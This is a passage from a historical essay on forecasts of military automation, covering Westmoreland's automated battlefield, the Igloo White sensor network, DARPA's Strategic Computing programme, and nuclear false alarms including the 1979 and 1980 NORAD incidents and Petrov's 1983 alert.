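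Thangam's remark was therefore out of date for clear photographs of everyday things, but recognition is harder on a battlefield. The contest did not include an enemy trying to fool the camera with netting, smoke or a stolen uniform. Accurately identifying a man with a rifle also does not show whether he is about to surrender, which was part of what Thring's robots would have had to judge.

### Why organisation was easier to forecast than perception

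| Forecast of 1968 | What had happened by 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeler: computers will control the performance of weapons | Guided missiles, warships and combat aircraft depend on them | Right |
| Wheeler: computers will enter policy and decision-making | Staffs use simulations and decision-support systems, though leaders still take the main decisions | Right |
| Wheeler: computers will administer programmes and operations | Armed forces run pay, supply and maintenance on them | Right |
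| Wheeler: some systems will be fully computerised and others will have human intervention | Both exist, sometimes as two settings of the same weapon | Right, but hard to get wrong |
| Thring: engineers will solve object recognition within a decade | Programs matched people at naming objects in photographs around 2015 | Wrong by decades |
| Thring: robots will make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years | People still fill the ranks of every army | Wrong |

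Wheeler's score somewhat overstates his accuracy, because he named areas in which computers would matter, and almost any military use of a computer falls into one of them. Thring's forecast had a deadline, which made it easier to prove wrong. Still, Wheeler could have picked the wrong areas. A writer in 1968 might easily have expected the military to use computers only in laboratories and missiles, and overlooked supply depots.

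Arendt partly explains Wheeler's success. She wrote that forecasts only project present processes, and come true if nobody acts and nothing unexpected happens. Thangam similarly blames many bad forecasts on people's habit of starting from the world as it is. Wheeler started there and still forecast well, because what he described needed only smaller and cheaper computers, which manufacturers were already producing every year. What Thring described needed a discovery, because nobody could write down the rules by which a person tells a soldier from a farmer. People find that task so easy that they underestimated its difficulty. Researchers eventually avoided the need for written rules by using programs that learned from millions of labelled photographs, which took computing power and collections of pictures that did not exist in 1968.

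Arendt did not apply her own scepticism to Thring. She complained that strategists present a hypothesis and then treat it as a "fact" a few paragraphs later. Three pages on, she listed the robot soldiers among things that "we know", to support her argument that a country's means of violence no longer showed how powerful it was. She had done the same a year earlier in the essay's first printing, *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969). She had evidently read Calder's book with some care, since Bard College's catalogue entry for her copy, *Unless Peace Comes* (2017), lists underlining and marginal lines. If a reader so suspicious of forecasts could take this one as settled within a year, officials with less time probably could too.

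Other chapters among the six that Thangam discusses show a similar pattern. Beaufre predicted that rifles, machine-guns, mortars and artillery would not fundamentally change, and they have not. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald imagined armies steering hurricanes at their enemies and setting off earthquakes with hydrogen bombs. Both remain far beyond anyone's ability. Like Thring, he expected science to master something complicated in nature soon enough for military use.

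The chapter on chemical weapons failed as a forecast for another reason. Marcel Fetizon and Michel Magat, two French chemists, expected drugs that cause temporary mental disorder to become weapons as medicine advanced. Medicine did advance, but Thangam credits political will with preventing the spread of such weapons. He suggests that frightening forecasts may help to prevent what they describe, in which case a forecast can turn out wrong because people heeded it. This defence does not help Thring much, because armed forces kept trying to build robots. In 2014 the US Marine Corps tested the LS3, a four-legged machine that carried supplies over rough ground, in Hawaii. It was still experimental and was designed to follow a human operator.

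An organisation can also adapt itself to a limited computer. When early machines could not read handwriting, armies printed forms with numbered boxes and trained clerks to fill them in. They dealt with part of the recognition problem in the same way, by fitting their own aircraft with transponders that answer a coded radio signal, so that radar operators did not have to recognise them by shape. But an army cannot make its enemy carry transponders, and enemy soldiers wear camouflage to make recognition harder.

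A partly reliable machine is also much more useful in an office than on a battlefield. A supply program that handles nine orders in ten correctly is useful immediately, because clerks can catch the errors before the lorry leaves. A robot soldier that identifies nine people in ten correctly shoots the wrong person every few encounters, and nobody can correct its mistake before it fires. Wheeler's computers could enter service while they were still poor because human delay left time to correct their mistakes. Thring's robots were meant to remove that delay, so they had to be nearly perfect before they could be used.

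## The automated battlefield: Westmoreland's forecast of 1969 and Strategic Computing in 1983

A year after Thring made his forecast from a university laboratory, General William Westmoreland made a similar one. As the US Army's chief of staff, he had money and troops to make it come true. He had commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968. On 14 October 1969 he told the Association of the United States Army, whose members included soldiers and defence companies, that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield".

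### Westmoreland's address

In *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, which the Congressional Record printed two days later, Westmoreland began with a weakness of the campaign in Vietnam. American troops had helicopters and ample firepower but often could not find the enemy, so commanders used more and more of the infantry just to search. Artillery and aircraft already caused over two-thirds of enemy casualties, and they could do most of the fighting if sensors could find the enemy.

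Armies also use large numbers of troops to "fix" an enemy, or hold it in place long enough to destroy it. Westmoreland argued that a force that always knew where the enemy was, and could fire at once, would have much less need to do this. His argument depends on speed, because soldiers walking at 4 kilometres an hour move 11 metres in ten seconds and more than 300 metres in five minutes. A shell that lands within ten seconds can hit them roughly where the sensor found them. If an officer spends five minutes checking first, the gunners need either a new location or someone to hold the soldiers still, so longer human delays bring back more of the need for troops.

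Westmoreland said that on the future battlefield the Army would locate, track and target enemy forces "almost instantaneously", using data links, computer-assisted evaluation of intelligence and automated fire control. It would watch the battlefield around the clock, and its first shot would be almost certain to kill.

Westmoreland still expected commanders to make decisions, with a system that "materially assists the tactical commander", and mobile troops to surround the enemy, block it or drive it to where it would be a good target. But he also expected the public to applaud inventions that would replace "wherever possible the man with the machine". He did not explain who would authorise an attack or how long that person would have. Someone would have to approve an almost instantaneous attack in advance, for instance by declaring anyone who moves in a certain area an enemy.

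Westmoreland based his ten-year forecast partly on history. He said armies had taken centuries to achieve the mobility of an armoured division, but little more than two decades to get from there to a division that moved by helicopter. He also counted hundreds of sensors, night-vision devices and information systems that the Army already had or was developing, so the main remaining task was to combine them. He had appointed a brigadier general to coordinate the work and was setting up a test centre at Fort Hood in Texas. This made his date more credible than Thring's, which depended on a discovery, although combining devices that detect movement does not produce a system that can recognise an enemy.

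Not everyone was impressed. The Texas Observer, a political magazine, reprinted his main sentences as reading for Thanksgiving and added, "Isn't that great? Boy!"

### Igloo White

The closest thing to an automated battlefield in 1969 was in Laos, where the US government did not publicly admit its military involvement until March 1970. North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads, and the US Air Force monitored the trail with a sensor system called Igloo White.

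According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the system began as part of a barrier that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, took up in 1966 as an alternative to bombing North Vietnam. The Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon, thought engineers could build it mostly from existing parts, perhaps in about a year. McNamara put the cost at about $1 billion. Westmoreland opposed the barrier, calling it "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical", because no fence would work without soldiers to cover it by fire. In January 1968, the military diverted some of the sensors to Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base. The sensors tracked the attackers so well that even the Marines, who disliked the barrier, praised the devices. Khe Sanh probably did a lot to change Westmoreland's mind.

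Aircraft dropped the sensors along the trail in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive. The network had about 20,000 sensors, most of which detected either ground vibrations or the sound of engines and voices. Their signals were too weak to reach the control centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so a relay aircraft circled the trail day and night. Its crew of 17 or 18 also analysed the signals, in case the link or the computers failed. At the centre, two IBM computers held maps of the trail and the position of every sensor. The order and timing in which a string's sensors went off gave a convoy's direction and speed. The computers sifted the data and analysts assigned the air strikes, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins*. An airborne command post directed the strike aircraft, which sometimes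 arrived within five minutes.

As in SAGE, machines gathered and transmitted the data and did the arithmetic, and people still decided on each strike. But those people often knew little about what was at the target. An Air Force general explained in 1971 that the sensors picked up sound but not images, so pilots bombed a whole zone instead of aiming at a particular truck.

The analysts had to tell trucks from wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and frogs. *Igloo White* (1971), a wartime report on the system, describes one way to improve the odds. Operators could switch on certain microphones remotely to check for trucks. They confirmed trucks only about 6 per cent of the time when they checked at random, but half the time when they waited for an engine detector next to the microphone to go off first.

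The North Vietnamese learned to fake the signs of human traffic. They drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool sensors that detected people by their sweat and urine. They also built one or two miles of new road a day, and some whole routes had no sensors. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks came down the trail to South Vietnam without the system detecting them.

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. The staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that most officials discounted such figures by about 30 per cent, and that the 1970–71 total exceeded the number of trucks the embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. A 30 per cent discount would reduce that total to 14,000. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the figures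 by 75 per cent, which would reduce it to 5,000.

The critics' figures were also weak. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the 75 per cent discount arbitrary, and cites the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported. The Air Force could respond to a signal within minutes, but decades later nobody could say how much the sensors had contributed. The published totals do not show how many of the trucks the sensors had found, and the AC-130 gunship, the most effective weapon against trucks, mostly found its own targets.

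### The Army's study of its intelligence analysts

In December 1968 the Army convened a working group to study how computers could help intelligence officers in the 1980s. The group's report, the US Army Advanced Materiel Concepts Agency's *Automated Intelligence for the Tactical Army, 1980/90* (1969), came out five months before Westmoreland's address. The group thought that software for a partly machine-assisted system already existed and that a more advanced version could be achieved within ten years. But it considered an automatic system, in which the officer only made spot checks, "very far away" and doubted that even a concentrated effort could produce one in twenty years.

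The group estimated programming time by how well people understood the problem. If they had already stated it logically, a program could be running within five years, but it might take ten if they had not shown that mathematics could handle the problem. It might take twenty if they could only describe the problem in words. The group gave no date for artificial intelligence because scientists were still trying to formulate the problem.

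It had looked for a clear account of how an analyst reaches the right conclusion and found none. Much of the process was intuition. Reports accumulated until they formed a pattern in the mind of the officer, who then searched for facts to support the hunch. Thring had faced the same obstacle with his robots.

The group therefore wanted the computer to remove irrelevant reports and look for patterns while the officer guided it and checked the results. One reason was that the existing programs did not always work. Another was that an officer who had kept up with the situation could take over at once if the computer failed, which would be much harder for an officer who made only occasional spot checks.

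Westmoreland's phrase "computer assisted" fits what the group thought possible in ten years, but "almost instantaneously" fits less well, because an officer needs time to guide and check a computer.

### How the programme escaped scrutiny

In January 1972 the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), the University of Oregon's student newspaper, printed a long attack on the automated battlefield. It argued that the programme had avoided criticism because it was split into pieces, with no budget line of its own, no main contractor and no public timetable, so nobody could show that it was late or over budget. The newspaper also complained that there was no central office to question. This was an exaggeration, since Westmoreland had named the Army's coordinator in his address, but Congress did learn about the programme late. More than 800 contractors attended a briefing on it in January 1970. Senator William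 Proxmire made the first prominent criticism in Congress that July, and said most of the senators he had asked did not know the programme existed.

Senators disagreed about the cost of the whole sensor programme, of which Igloo White was one part. Proxmire said it had already exceeded $2 billion, while John Stennis, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said it was no more than $1.685 billion. A Senate subcommittee then found that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion, though the Pentagon had not yet spent all of it.

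Proxmire also objected that the sensors could not tell soldiers from women and children. At closed hearings in November 1970, Major General John Deane largely agreed. The only way he knew to identify an enemy by sensor was to overhear a conversation that revealed who the speakers were. Otherwise commanders had to use their judgment and their knowledge of where friendly forces were. Deane believed the commanders he had known would not fire if they had doubts.

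Deane relied on hesitation as the safeguard, but Westmoreland's battlefield would leave little time for it. Deane's confidence may have been justified for commanders on the ground, who could ask a patrol what it had seen. An analyst looking at a signal on a screen hundreds of kilometres away had much less to prompt doubt. The vocabulary didn't encourage doubt either. When an investigator asked about false alarms, a major said the interpreters now called them "non-targetable" activations instead.

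### DARPA's plan of 1983

On 28 October 1983, four years after Westmoreland's deadline, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, proposed building machines that could interpret what they detected. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) argued that faster, longer-range weapons had sped up battles, so forces needed computers at every level of command, but existing computers could not handle unexpected events.

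The plan gives an example from a recent war. To defeat a radar designed to track aircraft automatically, the enemy sent in groups of four that suddenly split up in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it lost all of them. The solution was logically simple, but the troops couldn't program it into the machine. Removing the human operator had saved seconds in each engagement, but the troops now had to wait several days for programmers at home to write and test new software and fly it to the front.

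DARPA hoped to solve this with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, such as "if the group splits up, follow each aircraft separately". Users could change the rules quickly, and the program could explain how it had reached a conclusion.

DARPA wrote that machines would do complex tasks with little or no human intervention, so that people could set objectives and make the most important judgments. It acknowledged that commanders were worried about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war, when the rules for opening fire might change quickly. For defence against nuclear missiles, however, it thought "almost complete reliance" on automation was likely because there would be so little time, but it admitted that the factors affecting those decisions would be very complex and unpredictable.

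DARPA estimated the cost of the first five years at about $600 million in the plan's summary and about $500 million in a later chapter. It budgeted $295 million for the first three years, of which $48 million, or 16 per cent, was for military applications. Most of the rest was for chips, new kinds of computer, and research on vision, speech and reasoning.

The applications were nevertheless central to the case for the programme, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought it was rather futile to promise particular machines. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed Congress would not pay for a general "technology base", so he wanted specific machines with target dates. The dates were therefore partly meant to sell the programme, which makes them weaker evidence of what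 the researchers expected.

### The vehicle, the pilot's assistant and the fleet planner

The autonomous land vehicle was meant to cross up to 50 kilometres of open country at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, identify targets and report them. DARPA estimated that its vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers could perform 30 to 40 million. DARPA also wanted the computers to fit within 15 cubic feet.

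Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won a 42-month contract worth $10.6 million. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes the vehicle that the company first showed in May 1985. It followed a road for about 1,000 metres at walking pace, taking about 1,000 seconds. The software compared each camera image with the previous ones. If the new image looked unreliable, the vehicle continued along a path calculated from the older images, which it did for about 15 per cent of the distance. This was sensible on an empty test road, where stopping at every unreliable image would have made the vehicle useless, but Deane expected commanders to do the opposite and take no action when in doubt.

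In November 1985 the vehicle passed a harder test without relying on older images. By the end of 1986 it could drive at 20 kilometres an hour on a track with some obstacles, and in the summer of 1987 it chose its own route across country, around gullies and bushes. It was much less reliable outside the demonstrations. Shadows or changes in the light could make it behave differently from day to day, and one program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but not in a car park.

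After the November 1987 demonstration, Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told a review panel that the project was "too much demo-driven". The engineers were choosing existing techniques that would pass the next test instead of using new research. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle for experiments, but few researchers used it, and keeping it cost $3–4 million a year. The Army had no requirement for a robotic vehicle. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

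The Pilot's Associate, a set of five expert systems, was meant to help a fighter pilot plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess threats and choose tactics. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team under Lockheed and $8.8 million to one under McDonnell Aircraft, and the companies agreed to pay half the development costs. In a simulator in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. The computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes.

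Faster computers would eventually have solved that problem, but others were harder. Each expert system pursued its own objective, so the pilot sometimes got conflicting advice. If one program recommends attacking and another recommends going home because fuel is low, the pilot has more to think about than before. Lockheed reduced these conflicts by having the software infer what the pilot was trying to do, but it still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would lead. The Air Force had hoped to fly the system within about three years, but by 1991 it was clear that it would not enter service. Two of its managers wrote that year that the design had often needed technology that did not exist.

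The naval battle-management project was the most successful. DARPA wanted a system that would suggest what the enemy intended, propose courses of action and simulate their outcomes. The commander would choose a course of action, and the system would write the operational plan. The developers set up a test room at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. It received the same data as the real command centre but could not affect it. Naval officers tried each version of the system and reported its faults. By 1987 the system could do some planning tasks in as little as 90 minutes instead of 15 hours. A related system for individual ships also impressed the Navy in 1986 exercises, although it could not yet keep up with events.

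### The researchers' objections and DARPA's reply

Many specialists thought the aims were premature. Clinton Kelly of DARPA asked experienced vision researchers what the land vehicle could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were far too conservative and added about 20 per cent. The researchers protested, and the two sides compromised. Even Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, called the project "a real stretch".

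The Army had received a similar warning the year before. In *R&D Plan for Army Applications of AI/Robotics*, Brown, Fowler and colleagues (1982) examined ten possible systems in detail. They estimated that the Army could start developing only four of them within ten years and would have to wait until 2000 for two others. It could begin at once on simpler versions of four systems: a mine clearer, a planning aid, a machine for handling tank ammunition and a quick way for a division commander to look up data. None of these involved choosing whom to shoot. The long-range ideas included a fighting sentry much like the robot sentry in RAND's 1964 forecast.

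DARPA replied that a difficult application would advance the field by showing researchers where their methods failed, even if the machine fell short. The land vehicle did reveal how badly shadows and changing light disrupted the vision programs. But DARPA had presented the vehicle to Congress as a future weapon system, and this argument justifies it only as an experiment.

Other computer scientists objected to the purpose of the programme. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, argued that intelligent programs, like any others, may act wrongly in situations their designers did not anticipate. DARPA was proposing to rely on them in war, where such situations are common and realistic testing is almost impossible.

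The plan already contained DARPA's best answer, that users could question an expert system's reasoning and correct its rules. This is a fair reply for the fleet planner, whose users had time to read an explanation, but a much weaker one for missile defence, where nobody would have time. In the radar example, a new rule would have made the flight from the programmers to the front unnecessary, but someone would still have had to notice the enemy's tactic, think of the rule and test it.

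In November 1987 Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He wanted DARPA to fund only the most promising technologies and did not think AI was "the next wave", according to *Strategic Computing Initiative*, an encyclopaedia article. DARPA had spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing by 1993, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence.

### The two forecasts at their target dates

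Westmoreland's ten-year forecast ran to 1979. In 1983, DARPA expected its technology to emerge over the next decade, so 1993 is a fair date for judging that forecast. The table breaks both forecasts down by stage of human delay.

| Stage | Westmoreland's forecast in 1979 | Strategic Computing in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Armies had better radars and night sights, but none could watch a whole battlefield around the clock | Experimental vehicles could follow roads, but none could scout a battlefield alone |
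| Transmission and calculation | Data links worked, and computers for artillery fire were close to general service | The fastest computers had reached the planned speeds, but they filled a room |
| Interpretation | Computers sorted reports, and analysts drew the conclusions | Programs could answer questions in limited English, but could not reliably tell what an enemy was doing |
| Deliberation | Westmoreland had promised only help for commanders | Software had made some fleet planning ten times faster, but no pilot had an electronic assistant |
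| Authorisation | Commanders still gave it | Commanders still gave it |
| Hitting the target | Guided bombs and missiles often hit with the first shot, once a person had chosen the target | DARPA had not made this a main aim |

As Westmoreland predicted, detection and fire became much faster and more accurate, though this took more than ten years. But he was wrong that armies would be able to destroy anything they located, partly because they can locate something without knowing what it is. The problem of the truck counts also returned in the Gulf War of 1991, when American aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile missile launchers but a survey for the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

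DARPA's programme is harder to judge. In *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, Roland and Shiman (2002) found that even veterans of the programme disagreed about its purpose and achievements. The programme was fairly successful as computer research but largely failed to produce machines that could interpret a battle. Getting the land vehicle to drive itself was possible but took much longer than planned. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 212-kilometre race that DARPA held in the Nevada desert, although the organisers had given them the route and they did not have to identify any targets.

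Like Wheeler's computers, the fleet planner was useful despite its flaws because officers had time to correct its mistakes. Officers using modern targeting software still have time to do this, at least in principle. The planner could save more than 13 hours on a task, and the commander, who still made the decision, could use that time to act sooner or to reconsider.

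## Nuclear warning and the minutes left for doubt

DARPA expected defence against nuclear missiles to become almost completely automatic because there would be so little time to respond. A leader deciding whether to retaliate with nuclear missiles has hardly more time, yet the United States and the Soviet Union both kept people in charge of that decision.

### From launch to decision

After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), put the flight time of a Soviet intercontinental missile at about 30 minutes. Satellites would detect the heat of its motor shortly after launch, and radars would detect the missile several minutes later. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so anything that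 falsely triggers one, such as a large fire, is unlikely to trigger the other.

Better sensors gave people more time to think. American radars in the early 1960s could provide about 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites that followed provided 25 to 30, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

Officers use part of that time to work out whether the warning is real. Duty officers at four command posts, including NORAD, the US-Canadian command that analyses the sensor data in a Colorado bunker, first hold a "missile display conference" by telephone. If the threat looks possible, a "threat assessment conference" brings in senior officers, and a "missile attack conference" adds the president. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Carter, reports that officers needed just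 under six minutes to reach a firm conclusion during a false alarm in November 1979. Robert Gates, then a White House aide and later CIA director, wrote that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

| Step | Time needed | Minutes since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites report the launch | Up to 5 minutes | 5 |
| Officers judge whether the report is real | About 6 minutes | 11 |
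| The president decides | 3 to 7 minutes | Up to 18 |
| Aides reach and brief the president, and crews receive the order and launch | The remaining 12 minutes | 30 |

These 12 minutes are available only if nothing lands earlier. Hart and Goldwater warned that missiles from submarines near the coast could destroy many of the radars and command posts well before the intercontinental missiles arrived. *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (Campbell, 1985) gave submarine missiles 15 minutes from launch to impact. Even if satellites reported them instantly, six minutes of checking and seven of deliberation would leave two for everything else. Campbell allowed only two minutes for the decision. His figures should be treated with some caution, because he also gave intercontinental missiles a flight time of two hours.

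The time can be even shorter. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, to report a submarine missile off Oregon. A radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom later said that the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

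### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Planners were interested in it because Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy American land-based missiles in their fixed silos before they could be used to retaliate. Soviet leaders would also have less reason to attack if they expected to hit only empty silos.

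Bombers had the same problem in a milder form. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) reports that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) put more and more of its force on 15-minute alert in the late 1950s. But a bomber crew that takes off on a false warning can turn back, as the crews in "Fail-Safe" were supposed to, whereas nobody can recall a missile.

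Some critics confused launch on warning with automatic launch. In *'Launch On Warning'*, an article for the magazine Science for the People, Schaefer (1981) wrote that it would leave the decision "entirely to machines", but then said that the usual version would let the president answer yes or no, which she later called a veto. A president who must approve a launch is in the loop, one who can only veto it is on the loop, and a fully automatic system would give the president no say. American missiles needed a presidential order, so launch on warning would have kept a person in the loop.

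The critics had a stronger case when they doubted how much a president could contribute. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, objected to a "preprogrammed President". A leader with three minutes to decide can approve a plan written by others but can hardly question the evidence behind it. Nigel Calder, who had edited *Unless Peace Comes*, thought a president might refuse to act until warheads began exploding. Schaefer thought this reluctance wise but acknowledged that it would defeat the policy's purpose.

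Experts also disagreed about whether the United States needed the policy. The physicist Richard Garwin considered it a necessary deterrent and accepted some risk of error. Paul Warnke, a former arms-control negotiator, pointed out that land-based missiles made up less than a third of the strategic force, so bombers and submarines could still retaliate if the silos were lost. This is a strong argument for waiting if orders can still reach the submarines. A 1979 RAND study objected that the policy would let the Soviet Union decide when the United States used its missiles.

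Randall Forsberg, who directed a disarmament institute, predicted that nobody would fully automate a nuclear launch, but that faster procedures would make it possible to launch during an attack. She was largely right. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, found that American war plans had included this option since the late 1970s. He thought it weakened the older safeguard of first confirming that an attack was under way.

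### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC headquarters and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. A later National Security Archive posting gives the total as 1,400 missiles. Press reports said that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but according to the Archive, software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money.

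Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the sensor data did not match the display. Some satellite and radar data reached them without passing through NORAD's computer. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles shown on the screen. Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, told Carter that officers had conclusively dismissed the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment.

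By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Brown wrote that the nuclear forces took no additional alert measures, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had better access to the records, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

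Gates tells a more alarming story, which he heard from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and reported 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation before calling the president. Odom called again and reported 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates gives no date, but the Archive dates the calls to 9 November.

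The second sensor ended this alarm. Brzezinski did not doubt the warning, but his delay helped because better information was on its way. If the satellites had not been working, a few more minutes might only have made him more certain.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the missile counts would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

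The chip probably caused a six-second false reading on 28 May, which led to no alert. On 3 June the errors lasted longer. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the night from declassified documents. The documents conflict in places, so some of the times are approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.25 am | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
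| 2.27 | SAC sends its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2.28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2.29 | SAC's display has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 2.31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2.39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2.40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
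| 2.49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2.51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2.57 | The conference ends |
| 2.58 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers told Hart and Goldwater that they had recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and each command post had a different picture. So checking a second sensor again exposed the error, this time almost immediately. But the alert continued for half an hour afterwards, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

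Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. They considered the order to the bomber crews prudent because aircraft have only a few minutes to escape and starting the engines does not commit anyone to an attack. Podvig, however, sees no good reason for either conference, since the direct data already contradicted the display. The officers kept following their checklists, which apparently did not cover what to do when nobody trusted the display. He adds that a call to NORAD might not resolve the doubt if the display came from an AI program that NORAD's staff did not understand either.

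The senators also worried about the opposite error, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come first. An enemy could send a few absurd numbers ahead of its missiles so that officers would use up the warning time looking for a faulty chip.

The fault appeared again on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC sent its crews back to their aircraft, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. The conference took about two minutes to dismiss the warning, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

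SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. After June, the Air Force deliberately put a little human delay back into the procedure by requiring the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data first. NORAD also removed missile counts from the test message. The fault was never fully explained. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again, and Podvig points out that stray twos do not explain a display of 9,000 missiles on 28 May.

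### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

According to the National Security Archive (2018), senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

On the night of 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the centre that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. It sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could not have kept it secret. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), he recalled being in shock for 15 seconds. He decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false.

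Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment or software and saw no launch in the satellite's pictures. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, lists Petrov's other reasons for doubt: a sudden attack was unlikely even in a tense year, the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and the satellite system was new and known to make mistakes. RFE/RL adds that ground radars did not confirm the launches. But those radars could not detect missiles until late in their flight, so the lack of confirmation in the first minutes was weak evidence of a false alarm. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, reports that about 23 minutes passed before Petrov could be sure.

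Petrov's judgment therefore mattered more than that of any officer in the American cases. The pictures came from the same satellites as the alarm, so they were only a partial check. His doubts led him to decide quickly, and he reported the alarm as false while he was still unsure. An investigation later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Popular accounts say that he prevented a nuclear war, but Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. Officers at several higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet procedure was to wait for actual nuclear explosions before launching. Blair, however, believed that leaders with a report of an attack and a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's account of the procedure is detailed, but it rests largely on memoirs and interviews because almost no Soviet documents on these incidents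 are available. A written procedure is also only moderately good evidence of what frightened leaders would have done.

### What the safe endings can prove

Other alarms ended in the same way. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran training data for a visiting party official without telling headquarters. The system reported a missile attack from China, and officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent a combat-alert order to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Staff at all but one recognised the mistake and ignored the order.

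This is weaker evidence than it seems that people can be trusted to catch errors, because the sample is small. The 1978 alarm, the four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, and Petrov's alarm make six serious cases. If each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a nuclear launch, the chance that all six would end safely would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 per cent, so a good record is compatible with a dangerously high level of risk.

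The sample is also biased, because if one of these alarms had led to a general nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it. Anyone studying the record will therefore find only alarms that ended safely, whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

None of the alarms was caused by a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right each time, so the cases show what doubt can prevent but not what harm it might do if an attack were real.

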